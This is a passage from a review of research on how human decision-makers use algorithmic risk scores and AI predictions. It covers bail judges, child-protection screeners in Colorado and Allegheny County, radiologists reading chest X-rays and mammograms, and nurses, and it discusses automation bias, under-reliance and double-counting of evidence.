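The groups differed in how they used information outside the score. Angelova and colleagues trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from only the facts that went into the score. Such a model applies the judges' usual habits the same way in every case. The two models led to almost the same misconduct rate. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so their extra information helped. The weaker judges did worse than their model and would have made fewer mistakes by sticking to their usual habits.

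Some of the weaker judges' mistakes resemble false broken legs. They were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people with aggravating factors that did predict misconduct. They set cash bail more often, while the better judges more often required supervision or set conditions about drugs and alcohol. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones gave more weight to race.

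The weaker judges also reacted to events that had no bearing on the case before them. Some judges heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on release. Over the next four shifts, these judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 points, mostly because they detained people whom the tool recommended releasing. The misconduct rate among those they did release hardly changed. The weaker judges accounted for the fall, while the better judges' release rate stayed about the same.

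These comparisons are only suggestive, because they compare few judges on many characteristics. A court could not use them to decide which judges should be free to override the tool. But it could add to the score some of the facts that the better judges used, or tell judges how their past overrides turned out.

### A randomised trial with a different result

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, would have done better to follow a risk score. After an arrest, a judge there either requires cash bail or accepts a signature bond, which lets the person go without a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and criminal history, comes with a recommendation for one or the other. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, the researchers chose at random whether the judge would see the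 PSA and its recommendation.

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when the judge hadn't seen it. That share was 5.6 percentage points higher when the judge had. The share of people who had to post cash bail stayed at about 25 per cent, and the recommendations did not significantly reduce the share of wrong decisions.

The selective-outcome problem arises here too, because nobody knows how a person who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomly assigning which cases come with a recommendation removes much of the difficulty. Suppose that 75 of every 100 people in each group would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of those 75 without the recommendation and to 63 with it, the number who needlessly receive cash bail falls from 15 to 12. The fall would still be three if the unknown total were 70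 or 80, provided it was the same in both groups, which random assignment ensures apart from chance.

The PSA by itself is harder to evaluate because its recommendation did not take effect automatically in any group. But in about 70 per cent of the cases where the judge and the PSA disagreed, the judge was more lenient and gave the person a signature bond. The researchers could see what happened next in those cases, which let them calculate a fairly narrow range for the PSA's errors.

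Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA automatically would have led to significantly more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions. For new violent crime, it would also have led to more errors overall. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results. They used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings.

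### How both studies could be right

The trial's finding that recommendations did not help is compatible with the mid-Atlantic results. Judges who often override a good score when they shouldn't may do no better with it than without it. The findings appear to conflict over whether the score alone would do better than the judge.

The mid-Atlantic study compares judges with the score at the same release rate, while the trial tests the PSA's recommendations as they are. A score can outperform judges in the first kind of comparison but do worse than them in the second. In the example below, 150 of 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct if released.

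| Rule | Released | Misconduct among those released | Needlessly detained | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 850 | 120 (14.1%) | 120 | 240 |
| Score, at the judge's release rate | 850 | 100 (11.8%) | 100 | 200 |
| Score, at its own stricter cut-off | 650 | 60 (9.2%) | 260 | 320 |

The score in this example ranks defendants better than the judge does, but its recommendations are too strict. If a needless detention is as bad as releasing someone who commits misconduct, following the recommendations gives worse results than the judge's own decisions. It gives better results if a needless detention is less than 43 per cent as bad.

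A separate formula turned the PSA's ratings into recommendations, and these were stricter than the judge's decisions. The formula recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, while the judge required it in a quarter. The mid-Atlantic city developed its own tool using data on its own defendants, which recommended detention in only 16 per cent of cases.

The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Angelova and colleagues counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct, while the trial's analysis treated missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes separately. Only about 5 per cent of the Dane County cases involved a new violent crime. If cash bail is justified only for people who would commit one, a tool that recommends it for over a third of defendants must recommend it wrongly for at least 30 per cent of all defendants, however well it ranks them. The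 studies also differ in how they classify people who paid cash bail and went home. These people count as released in the mid-Atlantic study, but in the trial they count among those who received the stricter decision.

Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how bad a needless cash bail would have to be for the trial to show that the judge was better than the PSA. For new violent crime, it would have to be at least 0.35 times as bad as giving a signature bond to someone who then commits such a crime. For missed court dates, it would have to be at least 1.63 times as bad as giving one to someone who then fails to appear.

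Dane County would therefore have been unwise to follow the PSA automatically unless it cared much less about needless cash bail than about misconduct. This doesn't show that the judge was better than the PSA at ranking defendants by risk, because the comparison did not set the same rate of cash bail for both. The trial needs fewer statistical assumptions than the mid-Atlantic study, but it is much smaller and compares the same judge with and without the score. That judge may have resembled the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

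*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews a study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that a machine-learned score could reduce misconduct by up to 24.7 per cent, or detention by up to 41.9 per cent. Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. An algorithm improved on judges' decisions when it replaced only those where such mistakes occurred. When it replaced all of them, the result depended on how one weighed mistaken releases against unnecessary detentions.

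### Recommendations and blame

A recommendation can also change a judge's decision even when it gives her no new information about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a policy change in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether each defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not set cash bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The method for calculating the ratings stayed the same.

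Decisions not to set cash bail became about 50 per cent more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants than Albright would have expected from the trend for high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. Part of this increase may have come from judges who began considering the ratings only when the new policy required it. Albright estimates that judges had already used the ratings in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she concludes that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, although a rating could give judges little information about them.

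Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone against advice and he commits a crime, the public will hold her responsible, but if she followed a recommendation, the people who designed it share the blame. Suppose she regards releasing someone who commits misconduct as nine times as bad for her as detaining someone needlessly. Under the threshold rule, she will detain anyone whose risk is above 1/10, or 10 per cent. If the recommendation makes such a release half as bad for her, her threshold rises to 1/5.5, or about 18 per cent. She will now release a defendant with a 15 per cent risk, though her estimate of that risk has not changed.

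The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Albright did not measure blame. Judges may also have read the policy as a statement of what the state wanted, or have found it easier to accept a default. But the selective-outcome problem gives judges a reason to worry about blame. Everyone can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a particular detained defendant would have behaved well. A judge who wants to avoid visible mistakes will therefore detain too many people, even if she estimates every risk correctly. A lenient recommendation can offset that pressure, but a recommendation to detain adds to it, because a judge who overrides it bears the blame alone if the defendant commits a crime.

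## Child-protection screeners: a case where human judgement added value

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and cannot visit every family. Screeners decide which reports to investigate. If they dismiss a report about a child in danger, the abuse may continue, but an unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for a family. Some agencies now show screeners a risk score, much like the one the bail judges saw. Most of those judges did worse than the score, but the evidence on screeners is more favourable to human judgement.

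The most detailed evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. A hotline worker writes down each allegation, and a team of about five social workers usually discusses it the next weekday morning. The team looks up the family's history and must agree on what to do. It investigates about 30 per cent of reports.

The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. The chance of placement is under 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20. If we pick at random one child who was later placed in foster care and one who wasn't, the first has the higher predicted risk 76 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.

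The score is based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, and not on the new allegation. A child with no history may therefore score low even when a caller describes clear sexual abuse, which the agency must by law investigate. A long history may produce a high score even if the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

### The Colorado trial

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. A computer randomly assigned households to two groups. Teams could see the children's scores for half of the households but not for the rest. A family that was reported again stayed in the same group. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

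Abuse often stays hidden, so Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure harm. They counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs, and averaged them into an index.

When teams had the score, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21 per cent, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, but the drop was not quite statistically significant. The share of children in the worst 1 per cent on the index fell from about 1.5 to 0.6 per cent. Teams investigated no more families than before.

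These results are encouraging but not very secure. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them or the analysis of the worst 1 per cent. When they simply counted visits of any of the six kinds, the fall was 13 per cent (p = 0.10). The number of new reports about the same children did not fall significantly. In the January 2025 version of the paper, Grimon and Mills (2025) estimated the fall in injuries at 29 per cent, so the size of the effect seems to depend on details of the analysis.

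The evidence on inequality is weaker. Without the score, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families suffered more harm than others. The estimates suggest that the score more than halved these gaps, but none of the reductions was statistically significant.

Teams without the score were also more likely to investigate Black children than other children with similar scores. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was about 43 percentage points, and it almost disappeared when teams had the score. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and the effect was not significant in Grimon and Mills's planned analysis, which used the full 20-point scale.

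### Better choices without following the score

Teams investigated high- and low-scoring children at similar rates, whether or not they could see the scores. This raises the question of how the scores could improve teams' choices if teams didn't follow them.

Grimon and Mills suggest that teams considered how much an investigation would help as well as the child's risk of harm. Suppose one child has a 40 per cent risk, which another investigation would lower only to 38 per cent because the agency visited the family last month. A second child has a 15 per cent risk, which an investigation would lower to 5 per cent. A team with time for only one visit should choose the second child, although the first has the higher score. Within the previous year, the county's agency had investigated 30 per cent of the children with the highest score.

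Teams can prevent more harm with the same number of investigations if they choose better which children to investigate. Suppose that 20 of every 100 children will come to harm if nobody intervenes, and that an investigation prevents this half the time. A team that investigates 30 children, including six of those 20, will prevent three cases of harm. If it includes ten of them, it will prevent five. The share of children at risk among the 70 it doesn't investigate will also fall from 20 per cent to 14.

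Random assignment made the two groups of children in the trial similar at the start, and the agency did not investigate the children whom teams screened out after the first report. If those children came to less harm when teams had the score, the teams had probably chosen better. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, a difference just short of significance. Investigators, who were not shown the score, also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when teams had seen the score, compared with 6 per cent when teams had not.

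To find out what had changed in the meetings, Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' written notes. A statistical model used the topics in a note to predict whether the team had seen the score, but did only slightly better than chance. Mentions of siblings or custody became 7 per cent more common (p = 0.059), and words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", became 6.5 per cent more common (p = 0.039). The proposed explanation is that the score summarised the family's history, so teams spent less effort piecing it together and more on what had changed and who was looking after the children.

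Most of the reduction in harm also came from difficult cases. It was concentrated among children whose notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", whose cases took at least 15 minutes to discuss, or who had recently visited a hospital. This fits the proposed explanation, but the changes in wording were small, and notes are an incomplete record of how people reasoned. Seeing a score, whatever its value, might also have prompted teams to think about family history.

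Transcripts show such discussions more directly. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but considered very high or very low ones. When they departed from a score, they explained that it put too much weight on the past. That was a reasonable objection to a score based on past records, although people may also use it to justify a decision they have already made.

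Following the score more closely may sometimes help screeners. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. When supervisors saw a score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

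### Would the score have done better alone?

The Colorado trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone, partly because the law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. For children whose teams had not seen a score, they compared each team's decision with the one this rule would have produced. The shares below are rough calculations that assume the teams' decisions were unrelated to the score.

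| Team without the score | Rule based on the score | Approximate share of children | Harm under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Investigate | 9% | As observed |
| Did not investigate | Do not investigate | 49% | As observed |
| Investigated | Do not investigate | 21% | Assumed to be no worse than observed |
| Did not investigate | Investigate | 21% | Observed harm minus an assumed benefit |

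The assumption in the third row favours the rule, because it treats the investigations that the rule would have dropped as useless. For the fourth row, Grimon and Mills tried a range of values for the benefit of an investigation. They assumed that the benefit is the same for every child, except that hospital visits cannot fall below zero.

Teams with the score did better than this best case for the rule as long as an investigation reduced harm by less than one standard deviation. This limit is generous, because children in foster care differed from other children by only about half a standard deviation. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the score together outperform either alone, but the difference between the teams and the rule was not statistically significant. The evidence that teams did better with the score than without it is stronger, because it depends mainly on random assignment.

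Comparing which children the agency would investigate also requires few assumptions, because it doesn't require guessing the benefits. Under the rule, the agency would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without the score. The estimated gaps between groups were smaller when teams used the score than under the rule alone, but some of these estimates are imprecise.

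A less drastic policy would be to require an investigation at the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Compulsory investigations might therefore have helped teams that couldn't see the score, but would have added little for those that could.

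### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how screeners respond when a score is wrong. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gave call screeners a score from 1 to 20, which combined the predicted risk of foster care with the predicted risk of another report. The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions dropped the second prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. If the predicted risk of foster care was 18 or higher, a screener could decide not to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

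The fault made some database searches return zero, so the tool missed parts of a family's history and sometimes displayed the wrong score. The call workers could still see the correct records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one displayed.

Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. The results supported these choices, as the agency offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

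Workers paid some attention to the tool. In a follow-up with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) report that after its introduction, workers investigated 77 per cent of the cases that should have required a supervisor's approval to dismiss, up from 65 per cent. For other cases, the rate fell from 61 to 49 per cent.

The difference between 60 and 30 per cent probably overstates how well workers corrected the score, because the fault did not affect families at random. Among families with the same correct score, the odds that workers would investigate were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. A lower displayed score is unlikely to have made workers investigate more, so these families were probably in more danger for reasons that neither score reflected.

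It is also unclear whether workers noticed that the tool was faulty. Someone who read the records and listened to the caller would have investigated many of these families without suspecting a fault. The study shows that workers did not follow the displayed score blindly, which is enough to prevent some mistakes.

There is less evidence that workers resisted scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases in which the tool required approval to dismiss, and 57 per cent of those in which it did so by mistake. Fogliato and colleagues had only 41 mistaken cases, which gives the 57 per cent rate a standard error of almost 8 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Their regression even provides weak evidence of automation bias in these cases. Workers may have investigated some families because the tool required approval to dismiss the case.

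As in Colorado, relying on the score alone would have widened the racial gap. Workers with the tool investigated 62 per cent of cases involving Black children and 53 per cent of other cases. If the county had investigated the same number of cases but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the rates would have been 66 and 51 per cent.

### Which conditions helped?

Researchers have tested, at least indirectly, whether people override a score better when they have information it lacks. In Allegheny County, the fault removed information from the score but not from the workers' records, and later investigations suggest that the workers were right to override many of the low scores. In Colorado, teams chose better without following the score more closely, so they must have used something besides the score. Neither study randomly varied how much the screeners knew. Extra information is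 also not enough by itself, since the weaker bail judges had it too.

Discussion among colleagues is only a plausible explanation, because the Colorado trial did not compare teams with individuals. Larger teams did not reduce harm detectably more than smaller ones, although the score narrowed some gaps between groups more when larger teams used it. Even that finding is tentative, because team size was not randomly assigned.

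Having enough time may also have helped workers, but this has not been tested. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could inspect the records behind the score, but no one varied how long they had. In Colorado, the benefit was larger in cases with long discussions, but those cases were also harder, so this does not show that extra time helped.

Experience may also matter. Many call workers in Allegheny County had learned to interpret the records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The county could investigate this by comparing how often each group's overrides prove right.

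## Radiologists and nurses shown an AI prediction

Radiologists, like child-protection screeners, often have information that their software lacks. A program that reads chest X-rays may use only the image, while the radiologist also has the patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. If she combines her own evidence well with the program's prediction, she should do better than she or the program would alone.

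In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists manage this. The experiment, first reported in 2023, involved 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, so the task resembled their usual job. For each patient, they estimated the probability of several abnormalities and said whether each abnormality needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

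The radiologists worked in four conditions. They saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's predicted probabilities, or with both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 chest X-rays and used no other information about the patient.

Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient. They counted an abnormality as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50 per cent. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with those specialists. The main results held when the researchers defined the standard in other ways.

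By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it ranked them correctly 85 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own reached 88 per cent, so the radiologists' predictions contained useful information that the AI's did not.

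Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent, but seeing the AI's predictions had no detectable effect on their error. The radiologists clearly used the predictions, since the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent. The predictions also made them about 4 per cent slower. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence counted twice

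Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal observer who updates probabilities by Bayes' theorem. They describe each radiologist's final judgement with the equation

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(her own odds).

An ideal observer gives full weight to both the AI's prediction (b = 1) and her own reading (d = 1), and calculates the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction given what she has already seen. In the model that best fitted the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so they gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. In that model they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image.

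Two invented patients illustrate the effects of these errors. Suppose that 10 per cent of all patients have an opacity, and that missing one is twice as bad as a needless follow-up, which is roughly the weighting implied by the radiologists' own decisions. The radiologist should then, under the threshold rule, recommend follow-up when the probability of an opacity is above one third.

She puts the first patient's probability at 40 per cent, and the AI's prediction is 2 per cent. If the two really are independent here, she should divide her odds by 5.4, because the AI's odds are 1 to 49, against 1 to 9 for the average patient. That would bring her down to 11 per cent. If she gives the AI a quarter of its proper weight, she divides her odds by the fourth root of 5.4, which is 1.5, and arrives at 30 per cent. Her estimate is still much too high, but it is now below the threshold, so she no longer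 recommends a needless follow-up.

The second patient's X-ray has a faint shadow. Of every 100 patients with such a shadow, 30 have an opacity, so the radiologist's initial estimate is 30 per cent. The AI responds to the same shadow. It predicts 25 per cent for 10 of the 30 patients who have an opacity and for 35 of the 70 who don't. Given this prediction, the correct probability of an opacity is therefore 10 out of 45, or 22 per cent.

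For a patient with this kind of shadow, 25 per cent is a low prediction and should reassure her slightly. But if she treats the prediction as independent, she will compare it only with the average patient's 10 per cent, triple her odds and arrive at 56 per cent. Even if she gives the prediction only a quarter of its full weight, she will arrive at 36 per cent and recommend a follow-up that she otherwise would not have.

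Under-reliance alone could not have caused this harm. Someone who gives good evidence too little weight adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes her decision, it changes it to the one an ideal observer would make. Double-counting, however, can move her estimate in the wrong direction. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model with only under-reliance, it predicted that AI assistance would help over the whole range of predictions, which is not what happened.

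The evidence for double-counting is good but indirect. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and they compared only a few models. People may also have given the AI little weight because they were overconfident in their own evidence.

### How help and harm cancelled out

AI assistance reduced errors when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but increased them when its prediction was intermediate. It also made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure on their own, and less accurate when they had been confident that nothing was there.

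Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the radiologists' readings by how the AI's prediction would shift the estimate of someone who treats it as independent. The table gives the change in average error for each group, where error is the distance between the reported probability and the specialists' verdict of 0 or 1. The last column is an estimate for an ideal observer.

| Direction in which double-counting moves the radiologist | Share of readings | Observed change in error with AI | Change for an ideal observer |
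|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares of the readings, add up to a 0.002 increase in error, which is negligible beside the average error of about 0.22. An ideal observer's error would have fallen by about 0.077, or roughly a third. The "near-zero effect" combines a large benefit in a quarter of readings with a smaller harm in the rest.

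About 48 per cent of the radiologists improved with the AI. According to later analyses that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more.

### Dividing the X-rays between people and the AI

If radiologists gain nothing on average from the AI's predictions, a hospital might do better to give some X-rays to the AI and the rest to radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the X-rays for airspace opacity, using only the AI's prediction to decide who reads each image. They assumed a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing.

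How often radiologists should be involved depends on how much harm a missed diagnosis does. If the harm is valued at less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone, because a $10 reading would have to prevent at least one miss in every ten cases to justify its cost. If the harm is high enough, radiologists should be involved in 51 per cent of cases, in most of them without seeing the AI's prediction, and the AI should decide the rest alone. The most accurate division of cases produces fewer errors than having an unaided radiologist read every image, and saves about $4.90 per case.

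Ideal observers would never do better without the AI's prediction, so every case sent to a person would include it. The recommendation to withhold the prediction from radiologists is therefore based on how they use it, and better training could change that. These radiologists had no feedback on their decisions and no months of practice with the tool, and the AI dates from 2019.

A hospital could also choose a different AI. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports Moehring's view that a slightly weaker AI may help a doctor more if it learned from information she hasn't seen. The formula for correlated evidence in the section on alarms supports this view. In that section's example, a person with a d′ of 1.5 could not improve on an AI with a d′ of 2 when their evidence overlapped heavily. With an independent AI whose d′ was 1.6, she could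 reach 2.19 by combining its evidence with her own. She would also be right to treat that AI as independent.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In other experiments, doctors followed an AI too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

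| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. These rates imply that, over all 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group was right about 62 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced group about 64 per cent and the very experienced group about 71 per cent. Because 70 per cent of the AI's suggestions were correct, the first two groups would have done better by copying every suggestion, and the very experienced group would have done about the same.

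A fall in accuracy when advice is wrong doesn't by itself prove automation bias, because even advice worth following will sometimes mislead people. In a simpler yes/no task, suppose a person is right 77 per cent of the time alone and receives independent advice that is right 70 per cent of the time. By combining the advice optimally with their own judgement, they would be right in 91 per cent of cases when the advice was right, but in only 57 per cent when it was wrong. The radiologists did much worse than that when the advice was wrong.

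The radiologists had some reason to trust the AI, however. After ten correct suggestions in a row, a standard estimate of its accuracy is 11/12, or 92 per cent. In the yes/no task, a person who believed this estimate and acted on it perfectly would be right in only 20 per cent of the cases where the advice was wrong. The comparison is rough, because BI-RADS has several categories, but it suggests that part of the bias came from training cases that made the AI look more accurate than it was.

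The experiment also exaggerates how often such errors would occur in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that the AI was simulated, so the results measure how doctors respond to what they believe is an AI's advice and can't be applied directly to practice. An AI that was wrong less often would mislead radiologists in fewer cases, although they might trust it more each time.

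Experience protected readers more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features as aneurysms. In the cases with false marks, 19 of the inexperienced readers' 30 ratings were "unremarkable" without the AI, but only seven were with it. Very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings both times. With so few readers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the experts.

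### Nurses and a misleading risk score

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested how people respond to good, mediocre and bad AI predictions, and describe the study in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). About 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

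The researchers measured how much more concern participants showed for patients who had an emergency than for those who didn't. With the most accurate predictions, this difference was 53 to 67 per cent larger than without AI. With the most misleading ones, it was 96 to 120 per cent smaller. A reduction of 100 per cent means that participants could no longer tell the two groups apart, and a larger one means that they worried more about the patients without an emergency. For example, if they had rated emergencies at 7 and other patients at 4 without AI, a 120 per cent reduction would turn the difference of 3 points into −0.6.

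On this scale, one very misleading prediction cancels the benefit of nearly two very good ones. The net effect in a real ward would depend on how often each kind occurs, which an experiment with deliberately varied cases can't show.

The AI did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it, so an ideal observer could have used the strengths of both. But the nurses did not reliably recognise when the prediction was wrong, so they lost their advantage on those cases.

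These findings are consistent with the chest X-ray experiment, because a radiologist can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it when it misleads her. Dratsch and colleagues and Morey and colleagues also chose cases to include many bad predictions, while the chest X-rays came with whatever the AI predicted. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of medical studies, reports that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that examined it.

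### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal is to have doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In principle this keeps their judgement independent, and it does make their errors easier to study. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital can then count how often doctors changed a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result, and how often they changed a wrong one to a correct one.

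Such records can also show why people change their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw an AI's output and rated them again. They changed the category about as often because they trusted the AI more than themselves as because it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. This suggests people can become surer of a diagnosis without looking at the image again.

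There is less evidence that judging first improves the final decision. The review of thyroid diagnosis describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. Their advice on whether to take a biopsy was right in 69.8 per cent of cases before they saw the AI's result and 69.2 per cent afterwards. The AI's accuracy varied from 40 to 100 per cent depending on who did the scan, so part of the problem was image quality.

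In the chest X-ray experiment, 35 of the radiologists judged each case without the AI, then immediately judged it again with the prediction. The researchers found double-counting in the combined data from these 35 and another 33, who read the same cases in different conditions at least two weeks apart. A radiologist who has written down a probability of 30 per cent can't tell from that number how much of the AI's evidence she has already used.

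Clinicians may even do worse by judging first when the AI is good. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians worked through diagnostic cases either with conventional resources only or with an AI as well. Those without AI scored 75 per cent, those who consulted it after forming their own opinion scored 82 per cent, and those who consulted it first scored 85 per cent. The AI alone scored 87 per cent. The difference between the two groups that used AI was not significant overall, but those who consulted it first did 8.9 per cent better on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

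This AI was more accurate than the clinicians, so anything that kept their answers closer to its own was likely to raise their scores. Judging a case before seeing the AI's prediction should help most when the AI is wrong, and an average over cases where it was mostly right would hide that benefit.

### Prompts to think again

Doctors trained in the use of AI can still be misled by bad advice from it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 AI-trained physicians diagnosed cases with help from a language model. Those who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent.

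A prompt at the moment of decision might work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a randomised trial of one such prompt, which reminds physicians of the language model's overall accuracy and colour-codes each recommendation by confidence. The trial measures whether physicians then accept fewer wrong recommendations.

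Earlier results give some reason to doubt that showing the AI's confidence would help. The chest radiologists had seen the AI's accuracy figures and 50 worked examples, and its predictions already expressed confidence. The nurses saw percentages too. Both groups still moved in the wrong direction when the prediction was misleading. A confidence signal also can't help unless the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

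A prompt that only makes people more sceptical would help in some cases and do harm in others. Suppose it halves the weight the radiologist in the earlier example gives the AI, from a quarter to an eighth. For the patient with the faint shadow, her estimated probability falls from 36 to just under 33 per cent, and she correctly leaves out the follow-up. For the other patient, it rises from 30 to 35 per cent, and she recommends an unnecessary follow-up. A useful prompt would have to make her consider what the AI could have detected that she hadn't.

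### Explanations

An explanation could answer that question, but those tested so far have often had little effect. The notes given to Morey's nurses highlighted relevant data, which sometimes didn't support the prediction. Yet the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, swayed participants far more, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Notes without a percentage influenced participants in the same directions as the predictions, but less strongly.

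The review of AI-assisted medical decisions found that explanations had less consistent effects than the AI's correctness or the clinician's prior attitude to it. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Outside medicine, the vehicle-selection experiment described earlier found a more favourable effect on overall accuracy, but not on whether people resisted a reliable system's mistakes.

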